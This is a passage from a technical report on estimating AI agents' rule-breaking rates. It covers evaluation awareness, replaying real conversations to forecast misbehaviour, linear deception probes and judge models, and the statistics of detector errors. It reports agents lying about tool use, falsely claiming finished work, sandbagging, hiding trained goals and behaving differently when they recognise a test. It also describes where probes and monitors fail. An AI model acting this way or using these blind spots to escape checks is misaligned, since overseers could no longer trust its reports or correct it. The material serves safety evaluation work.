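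The worst case is an agent that never breaks a rule when it recognises a test. If it recognised tests as well as GPT-5.2 did when asked, it could defect in only 1.1% of its test runs, compared with 94.6% of its real runs. Its real defection rate would be 86 times its tested rate. The payment company's bound of 0.57% after 520 clean trials would rise to about 49%, and with perfect recognition the clean record would provide no evidence about the real defection rate. How close real models come to this depends on whether recognising a test changes what they do.

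### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

*Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a study by AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire, found some evidence that models behave more safely when they recognise a test. According to a summary of the study in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, open models mentioned being evaluated in about 3% to 6% of runs, and in those runs they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one point. That difference matters little for a model that complies with a fifth of harmful requests, but it is nearly twice the 0.57% bound.

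The comparison may also overstate the effect, because the requests that look most like tests are often ones a model would refuse anyway. When the OLMo researchers compared runs of the same question with and without a mention of testing, the difference in refusals varied widely across training stages.

Researchers can also study the effect by telling the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how models' own values bias their answers. In one of its tasks, adding a note that the prompt was an evaluation greatly reduced the bias for almost all models. But the note may also work as a warning to be careful, so it could have a larger effect than a suspicion the model forms by itself.

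Experiments on eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, suggest the opposite. The researchers edited the models' written reasoning on four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering harmful requests, tempting misaligned choices, moral dilemmas and political statements. In some runs, a third of the way through the reasoning, they inserted a sentence about being evaluated and let the model continue. As a control, they inserted a sentence about the model's thinking that was unrelated to tests. In other runs, they cut the reasoning just before the model first mentioned a test, then resampled until it finished without mentioning one.

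Neither edit changed the answers much. On a scale where 0.1 is conventionally a small effect and 0.3 a medium one, inserting the sentence had an effect of at most 0.06 and removing the mentions at most 0.12. The researchers also compared unedited runs that mentioned testing with runs of the same prompt that didn't, and the share of each type of answer differed by at most 3.7 percentage points. On the benchmark of tempting misaligned choices, the closest of the four to a honeypot, they found no meaningful shift for any model under any condition.

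This is probably because the models had settled on an answer before they wrote about being tested. The inserted sentence raised noncommittal answers to the political statements by 11.3 points when it came at the start of the reasoning, but made almost no difference when it came a third of the way through.

These results have two weaknesses. First, the models rarely misbehaved on the safety and alignment benchmarks, so awareness of being tested could have improved their behaviour only a little. Second, a model may still recognise the test after its remark about testing is deleted. The models often wrote a similar remark again, and the researchers frequently reached their limit of 20 attempts.

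In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the recognition of being tested that underlies a model's written remarks about it. They found the neurons whose activity differed most when a model was writing about being tested, and fixed the activity of 5,000 of them at its ordinary average. The share of runs that mentioned testing, which had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, fell to at most 1.4%. In the model QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in runs that had never mentioned a test. Losing the written remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall occurred because the same neurons also push the model towards refusal directly.

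This helps reconcile the two sides. A remark about testing has little effect of its own, so editing it does little. Runs with such remarks still contain more refusals, partly because some of the same neurons are involved in both. This overlap also makes it harder to interpret experiments in which behaviour worsens after researchers suppress a model's awareness of being tested, since the suppression may have weakened refusal itself.

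In experiments of this kind on its own models, Anthropic found that suppressing awareness of being tested modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, and otherwise had limited effects, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that wondering about a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also happen in real use. Feng and colleagues' results fit that explanation. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's tests from April 2026, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

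These results are mildly reassuring for the payment company. It worries mainly about an agent breaking a rule unprompted, and awareness of being tested has had larger effects on how models respond to people trying to misuse them. But none of these experiments tested agents on workplace rules like the company's.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse than it would in deployment. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that models may comply with harmful requests more readily when they see no real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open models and found that presenting a request as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 points. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that, over 52 prompts, Qwen3-32B refused 21.9 points less often when its reasoning treated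 the prompt as a test of its ability rather than of its boundaries. Most of that difference came from a minority of the prompts, and without the 21 most influential it was 4.6 points.

A tester can't correct for an agent's awareness of being tested by adding a fixed safety margin, because that awareness can change its behavior in either direction. An agent that thinks the money is fake might release it in a test but hold it in deployment, or it might hold it in the test because it thinks someone is checking, then release it in deployment.

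### When the model doesn't mention the test

Searching an agent's reasoning for mentions of testing will miss some of its awareness of being tested. Heidari and colleagues could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of their six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the strength of this signal correlated only weakly with what the models wrote (below 0.19). One possible reason is that the signal partly reflects the style of benchmark questions rather than recognition of a test.

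Montoya, Haskins and Adams showed in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that a model can act on evaluation awareness without stating it. They trained coding models to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a function handles) more often in tests than in deployment. They resampled the reasoning until they could detect no mention of evaluation. The main model still used type hints 7.0 points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. The researchers trained this behaviour in, so the experiment doesn't show how often it arises by itself.

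Agent tests may be especially prone to this problem. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open models almost never mentioned a test in scenarios built to tempt agents into misbehaving. Awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. Testers might therefore gain more from giving the agent a job someone would really assign than from adding convincing email signatures.

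Researchers are also building models that are known to recognise tests without saying so, to check detectors such as activation probes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one such model, which outputs a meaningless marker when it recognises a test and never mentions the test in words.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI builds the test from real use, so that the model has little to recognise as a test. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. They take conversations that people had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checks the replies for misbehaviour, and they use the share it flags as the forecast of the new model's misbehaviour rate in deployment. After release, they run the same grader on real replies and compare the result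 with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with an attached file. The grader looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or support for extremism, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. Few of these are defections by an agent, but most are similarly rare, occurring in fewer than 100 of every 100,000 replies.

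OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as evaluations about as often as it did real traffic (5.1% versus 5.4%).

In the main test, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered final forecasts on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but no one on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

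### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation predicted well whether a problem would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had previously drawn bad replies and cover only harmful content. In the categories where the two could be compared, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases over three model releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), including all 7 (54%) that the existing tests got right. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

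Three of the existing tests' six misses were for extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the few extremism prompts chosen for these tests, so the tests predicted no change each time. But the real rate went from 0.1 to 2.0 to 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies, with changes of up to 18-fold.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, so a true rate of 10 might get a forecast of 15 or 6.7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation's forecast was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

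Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But such a forecast is bound to do badly in those categories, and nobody knows in advance which they will be. The simulation also beat rate estimates from the existing tests in 6 of 9 categories. That result is only suggestive, because the researchers corrected an error in the estimates after seeing the outcomes.

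The forecasts for some categories were excellent and for others far off, as these rates per 100,000 replies from Williams and colleagues show:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
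| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. It was for a large fall, but the rate more than tripled, so assuming no change would have been much more accurate. If the payment company's forecast of one unauthorised payment were too low by the same factor, there would be 21.

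To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining difference had to come from the software around the model or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the software, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI had hundreds of thousands of real conversations and had built the production system itself, but its test environment still differed enough to produce a 21-fold error.

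The simulation can also reveal failures that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have found it before release. But this is only one example, and the failure was fairly common. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The method also depends on the grader, which can detect some kinds of deception only if it can read the model's reasoning and that reasoning is honest.

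### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's run is harder to replay than a chat because each step depends on files, databases and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses.

They tried this on about 120,000 runs by coding agents that OpenAI staff had used. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to some network services. A judge model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and asked to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of the extra material, and 49.5%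 of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a stronger model might still notice differences. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, which is good evidence that the simulated tools didn't distort the rates much. Williams and colleagues also forecast rates for GPT-5.5, which were higher in most categories, but they don't report how these forecasts compared with the rates in real use. The accuracy figures for chat therefore can't yet be applied to agents.

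A payment company would have an easier job in one respect. Its payment tool does far fewer things than a programmer's computer, so the company could probably simulate the tool with ordinary code.

### Using public conversations

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with each new model. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Estimates from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

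Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking at about its real-world rate when tested on old public conversations. But for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or about having finished work, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for most of that difference, because 95% of all the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Public chats contain little of the long, tool-heavy work in which agents would break rules, so an outside tester can't yet use them to estimate an agent's defection probability.

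### A new team with no past traffic

The payment company's ten agents have never worked before, so the company has no runs to replay. It can instead build test cases from last year's payments. These are more representative than invented cases and harder for the agents to recognise as tests.

Those records contain only what people did. They don't include the notes, tool calls and errors an agent would have accumulated before it reached a missing approval. They also lack messages between agents, which may change how each one behaves. Even with good logs, replaying a single reply is a weak test for an agent whose violation might follow from dozens of its own earlier steps. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments with chat, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but a chat reply rarely depends on such a long chain of actions.

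The remaining option is to create the traffic. The Claude Opus 4.8 system card reports that when the model mentioned more often than recent models that it was being tested, Anthropic relied partly on internal pilot use and on test environments it believed the model couldn't tell from real use. The payment company could likewise give its agents real payments and have an employee confirm each one before any money moves. The agents' instructions shouldn't mention this check, since an agent may behave differently if it knows someone will catch its mistakes.

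If the agent made 1,000 pilot payments and none were unauthorised, the upper bound on the rate of unauthorised payments would be 0.3%, or about 30 over the full exposure. That bound is 30 times as high as the one from 30,000 artificial payments, but the company would need far fewer assumptions to apply it to real work.

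## What can activation probes add, and how do detector errors change the estimate?

Even a pilot with real payments can miss that an agent considered skipping an approval and decided against it, or that it lied in a report nobody checked. An activation probe, which reads the model's internal activity, might detect both. But probes miss some cases and raise false alarms, and so do the judge models that score many tests. A company that uses either has to correct its estimate for those errors. When defections are rare, the uncertainty in that correction can be larger than the defection rate.

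### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. To train one, researchers collect activations from examples labelled honest or deceptive, then find the weights that best separate the two groups, usually by logistic regression.

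Much current work starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the probe is trained on pairs of examples. One example tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one, and both continue with the same factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the statement, so the probe has to learn the effect of the instruction rather than whether the statement is true.

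The researchers need a threshold to turn scores into alarms, and a common one is the score that only 1% of ordinary chat replies exceed. The detector's sensitivity is then the share of deceptive examples it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest ones it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. The AUROC here is the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. It summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how well the detector works at the threshold a company will use.

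Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a sensitivity of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work for *Did you lie?* and found a mistake in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the sensitivity to 73.2%.

### A high AUROC with few detections

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart the two measures can be. The benchmark gave agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, and put them under pressure, for example with a notice from someone in authority or a tool that failed. A judge model compared what each agent told the user with what it did. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread.

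The probe for such false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but only 37 runs contained a false claim. At a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 7 of those runs (18.9%). At 2% it caught 21 (56.8%), and at 5% it caught all 37.

Those false-positive rates are per turn, but the sensitivities are per run, and the benchmark's runs average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs at least once, and the 5% rate at the threshold that caught every false claim would flag 56%.

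The probe read the activations of a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the Gemini agents' transcripts, rather than the agents' own activations. It can therefore pick up signs of deception in the text, but it can't reveal an intention that an agent kept out of its transcript.

### Probes for sabotage

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes on about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary job and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden second task.

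An agent can break a rule without saying anything false, so the researchers added a question after a tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" If the agent had started on the hidden task, "No" was a lie. They compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of simulated computer tasks. The strongest language-model monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning scored 0.977 and 0.976. The gap could be much wider at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, with Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3. Probes also cost far less to run.

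These are the most encouraging results for a company that wants to monitor agents, but they come from agents instructed to sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold on the same honest steps they used to measure the false-positive rate. On long runs, a general question caused false alarms, so they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task. The payment company could ask whether the agent had released a payment without approval, but it would have to measure the false-positive rate on its own payments.

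A probe for lies also misses honest mistakes. An agent that misreads a screen and believes it has both signatures will sincerely answer "No". Such a probe would probably miss many of the accidental violations in *Unfinished-Bench* for the same reason.

### Why probes transfer poorly

A probe that works on one kind of deception often fails on another. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten datasets, and the best general probe had an average AUROC of 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results. The standard probe also raised false alarms on fiction. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson, and the probe flagged its truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive.

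Probes can do worse than guessing on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabricated claims and other common lies, then tested them on cases where a model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Several had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.16, so they usually gave honest answers higher scores than lies. A probe trained on half of those cases and tested on the other half had an AUROC of about 0.95. The model's activations therefore did contain information that could identify these lies, but a company would need examples of the same kind of lie to train a probe to find it.

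In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that a change in writing style can make a probe fail. On the largest Gemma 3 model, a probe with a nearly perfect AUROC fell to an average of 0.485 across eight styles, including those of a pirate and a poet. A probe trained on four of these styles averaged 0.983 on the other four, but it also read a different layer, where a probe without the extra training already averaged 0.921. More varied training data therefore helps, but it accounts for only part of the rise from 0.485 to 0.983.

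Kumar's results also raise doubts about what these probes detect. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and given the correct answer. The probe detected those examples just as well as real lies, so it may have been detecting the instruction. Most agents that break a rule at work have not been told to lie.

Cooney and colleagues tested probes on models that lie without being instructed to. They fine-tuned models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. A probe like Goldowsky-Dill's had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers left unflagged) of 0.85 on instructed lies but 0.52 on these trained lies, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still carried some information, but a threshold set on ordinary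 chat no longer separated lies from honest answers.

The models in these tests weren't trying to defeat the probe. Earlier studies found that probes can lose most of their accuracy under deliberate adversarial pressure, so the sensitivity measured in these tests may not hold under such pressure.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose an agent defects in 1 of 10,000 runs, and a detector has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million runs, the detector would flag 50 of the 100 runs with defections and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean runs. Only 50 of the 10,049 flagged runs, about 0.5%, would contain defections.

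In general, if $p$ is the defection probability, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}.$$

Medical statisticians call the share of alarms that are real the positive predictive value, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains. A detector that caught every defection would raise this share only to about 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 20,000, which is 200 times lower than the 1% at which researchers usually test probes.

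Over the payment company's 10,000 runs, this detector would raise about 100 alarms, though only one defection is expected. Employees could read 100 records, so the false alarms are manageable. But if the company used the alarm rate as its estimate, it would overstate the defection probability about a hundredfold.

### Correcting the rate for detector errors

If the company knows the detector's error rates, it can work backwards from the alarms. Let $a$ be the alarm rate, the share of all runs that the detector flags. Alarms come either from defections that it catches or from clean runs that it flags by mistake:

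$$a = sp + f(1-p).$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{a-f}{s-f}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. With $a = 5\%$, $s = 50\%$ and $f = 1\%$, the corrected rate is 8.2%. If the alarm rate is lower than the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number, so one of the inputs is inaccurate, perhaps only by chance.

The corrected figure can be very uncertain. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. An earlier study had put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its false-positive rate at 3.1%, so the corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which the earlier study had measured on only 32 people without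 HIV.

This problem is far worse when defections are rare. With a detector that has 50% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, an agent that never defects triggers alarms in 1% of runs, and one that defects in 1 of 10,000 runs triggers them in 1.0049%. To tell the two apart, the company would need a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate $f$. Just reducing the standard error of $f$ to the size of that difference would take about four million runs known to be clean. With perfect scoring, the company could rule out a defection rate of 1 in 10,000 directly with only about 30,000 clean trials.

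People can remove this obstacle by checking every alarm. If they reliably dismiss the false ones, $f$ is effectively zero and the formula becomes $p = a/s$, where $a$ is now the rate of confirmed defections. The estimate still depends on the sensitivity $s$, because nobody has checked the runs that the detector didn't flag.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose reviewers check every alarm from $n$ independent runs and confirm no defection. Each run has a probability $sp$ of containing a defection that the detector catches. The rule of three therefore puts the upper bound on $sp$ at about $3/n$, and the bound on the defection probability at

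$$p \approx \frac{3}{ns}.$$

If a detector misses half of the defections, the upper bound on the defection rate doubles. For the payment company's 520 clean trials, it rises from 0.57% to 1.15%. In *AgentDecept*, the detector caught 7 of 37 cases, a sensitivity of 18.9%, which would give a bound of 3.0%. But 7 detections out of 37 are also consistent with a true sensitivity as low as 9.2%, which would raise the bound to 6.2%. Because the 6.2% figure combines two 95% bounds, its guaranteed confidence is only 90%.

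A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% should raise about five false alarms in 520 clean runs, and the chance that it raises none is about 0.5%. If it raises no alarms at all, rather than just no confirmed ones, the company should check that the detector is working before treating the result as evidence that the agent follows its rules.

### The same errors in judge models

A judge model that scores transcripts is also a detector, so the same formula applies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates on a human-labelled calibration set and including the uncertainty from that set in the final interval.

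Correcting for detector errors can raise or lower the estimated rate. For example, AISI used a monitor to estimate a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and called this a lower bound. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of cheating runs. The corrected rate would be 16.6% if the false-positive rate were 1%, but 12.1% if it were 5%. With an 80% catch rate, the reported figure is a lower bound only if the false-positive rate is below about 3.3%.

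A judge can also fail completely without anyone noticing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated quality check passed every conversation, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the judge model wrote 114 notes about problems with the order or its confirmation. Its scoring form had no category for these problems, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The final check didn't use those scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

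For quality defects, that check had a sensitivity of zero and a false-positive rate of zero. The correction then divides zero by zero, and more conversations would not help. The payment company should therefore insert some known violations into its test records and confirm that each one produces an alarm at the end of the process. Those violations should depend on several steps, since the ordering agent's judge was weakest on defects visible only by comparing turns. An unapproved payment is often of this kind, because the signature is missing early in the run and the payment comes later.

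Even a good calibration applies only to cases similar to those it was measured on. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. It measured the judge's error rates on 164 pairs and applied them to 65,704, which assumes that the rates were the same throughout. Reusing one calibration for several agents also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates whichever model it is scoring, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. That assumption could easily fail if one agent explains its violations openly and another writes reports claiming that it complied.

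### Choosing which runs to review

Probes are most useful now for deciding which runs people should read. Suppose the company has 30,000 test runs and time to review 300, and 10 of the runs contain a false report that its code can't detect. A random 300 would contain 0.1 of those 10 on average. If a probe with 50% sensitivity flags about 1% of runs, reviewing those would find about five. The company doesn't need to know the sensitivity exactly for this purpose, because people make the final decision and a poor probe only wastes their time.

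To estimate a rate, the company also has to review a random sample of the runs that the probe didn't flag. If it reviews 300 and finds no defections, the upper bound on the rate among unflagged runs is 1.0%, the same bound that 300 clean runs would give without a probe. The probe still helps the company find more defections to learn from.

### Finding intent that behaviour doesn't show

A probe can sometimes distinguish two models that write the same thing. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models fine-tuned to have different hidden goals and asked both about a goal that only one of them had. Both models denied having it. With the reasoning removed, the text didn't show which denial was a lie, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

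Across eight such models, including seven from Cooney and colleagues, the probe's AUROC was 0.904 to 0.997 for five and 0.63 to 0.83 for the other three. Comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. A company with access to those probabilities should try comparing them first.

An alarm of this kind is a reason to investigate, but it should not be counted as a defection. An agent that considers skipping an approval and then requests it has kept the rule. If the company counted it anyway, it would be estimating how often agents consider breaking the rule.

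The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, as one of the eight models shows. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. When the system prompt described an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. When the prompt described a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. A company that tested only the free version would have missed the problem, much as it would with an agent that behaves well because it recognises a test.

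### Can a quiet probe lower the estimate?

The most ambitious use of a probe would be to argue that an agent is safer than its behaviour alone can show, because the probe found no sign of bad intent. The strength of this evidence depends on the probe's sensitivity. In the enterprise setting, a denial that the probe did not flag would cut the odds of a hidden goal by a factor of about 16. In the free setting, where the probe's sensitivity was no higher than its false-positive rate, such a denial would leave the odds unchanged.

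So the company needs to measure the probe's sensitivity on real defections of the kind it fears. To show with 95% confidence that the probe catches at least 90% of them, the probe would have to catch 29 out of 29. An agent that defects once in 10,000 runs would need about 290,000 runs to produce that many, and by then the company would have a good direct estimate of the rate and little need for the probe.

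Honeypots such as those in *Unfinished-Bench* can produce defections faster, and without telling the agent to break a rule. These defections would test a probe better than prompted lies would. But they come from tempting situations and mostly from models that a careful company wouldn't deploy, so the probe's sensitivity could differ for a safer agent in ordinary work.

Even the labels are uncertain for hidden intent. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model that says false things may have learned a reflex, may be playing a role, or may believe what it says. For example, when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was very hard to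 convince otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie. Cases from real use are also ambiguous, and usually have more possible explanations.

A company can use deliberately trained examples in place of real ones to check that an alarm reaches the people who should see it, compare two probes on the same cases, and discover failures such as the one with free users. It can't use them to measure a probe's sensitivity to real defections, because a behaviour that researchers add by fine-tuning may leave different traces from one that emerges in a developer's own training.

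A missed example is also hard to interpret. One of Cooney and colleagues' models deliberately does badly on maths questions in English. This model and a sister version mentioned holding back in their reasoning on an average of 94% of new maths questions, which seemed to be convincing evidence of a hidden goal. Yet Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on the model's denials of this goal. After they showed the model an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They conclude that the model may not have known about its goal when they first asked, in which case the probe was right not to flag a lie.

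Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in all such tests. To confirm that a trained model is lying, researchers need evidence of what it believes, such as its written reasoning or how it translates a sentence whose grammar depends on the user's gender. Their examples therefore include only lies that some method could already detect. A judge that read the models' reasoning did best on these examples, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to select them.

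## How do the figures for single agents combine if agents fail independently?

A defection probability describes one run by one agent, but the payment company needs to know the probability that at least one of its ten agents will make an unauthorised payment in 10,000 runs. The simplest way to calculate this is to assume that runs are independent, so that a defection in one run doesn't change the probability of a defection in another. This assumption may not hold for agents that share a model, a prompt or an input, and an agent's defection rate may change when it joins a team. Still, the independent case shows how demanding a target for the whole system is, and some of its results hold without independence.

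### The chance of at least one defection

When $N$ agents perform $T$ runs each with defection probability $p$, all $NT$ runs stay clean with probability $(1-p)^{NT}$, just as in a test of that many trials. The any-defection risk is therefore

$$R = 1-(1-p)^{NT}.$$

With ten agents, 1,000 runs each and a defection probability of 1 in 10,000, the risk of at least one defection is $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or 63%. On average the company would see one unauthorised payment, with a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more.

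The formula depends only on the total number of runs. One agent that handles all 10,000 payments carries the same risk as ten agents that handle 1,000 each, so adding agents raises the risk only if they add runs.

| Defection probability per run | Any-defection risk over 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.0% |

To start from a target for the system, the company can solve the formula for $p$:

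$$p = 1-(1-R)^{1/(NT)}.$$

Keeping the chance of at least one defection in 10,000 runs to 1% requires a defection probability of about 1 in a million per run. Ruling out anything higher takes about three million trials without a defection, or roughly 300 for every planned run, and this ratio is the same for a deployment of any size. It falls to about 28 if the company accepts a 10% risk, and to about four if it accepts 50%.

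If the agents have different rates, the company multiplies their separate chances of not defecting to get the chance that none of them defects. Suppose nine agents defect once in a million runs, the tenth defects once in 10,000, and each does 1,000 runs. The risk that at least one defects is then 10.3%. Replacing the tenth agent with one as good as the others would lower that risk to 1%, while making the other nine perfect would lower it only to 9.5%.

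### A bound that doesn't need independence

The union bound replaces multiplication with addition. If agent $i$ performs $T_i$ runs with defection probability $p_i$, then

$$R \le \sum_i T_i\,p_i.$$

However the runs are related, the chance of at least one defection is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, because the sum counts a deployment with two defections twice but never leaves one out. If each run has a 1 in a million chance of defection, this union bound for the company is 1.00%, against 0.995% with independence. At 1 in 10,000 the bound is 100%, which puts no useful limit on the risk, although the sum is also the expected number of defections.

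So when one defection is enough to cause harm, the company loses almost nothing by dropping the assumption of independence, as long as the risk is small. If defections tend to cluster, the chance of at least one is lower for the same expected number, though each cluster does more damage. The company still needs each agent's defection probability in the deployed system to calculate the bound.

### When two of three agents must defect

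The company could instead have three agents examine every payment and let the payment software release the money only if at least two of them agree. An unapproved payment then goes out only if two or three agents defect on it. A given pair defects while the third agent keeps the rule with probability $p^2(1-p)$. There are three such pairs, and all three agents defect with probability $p^3$, so the system fails with probability

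$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

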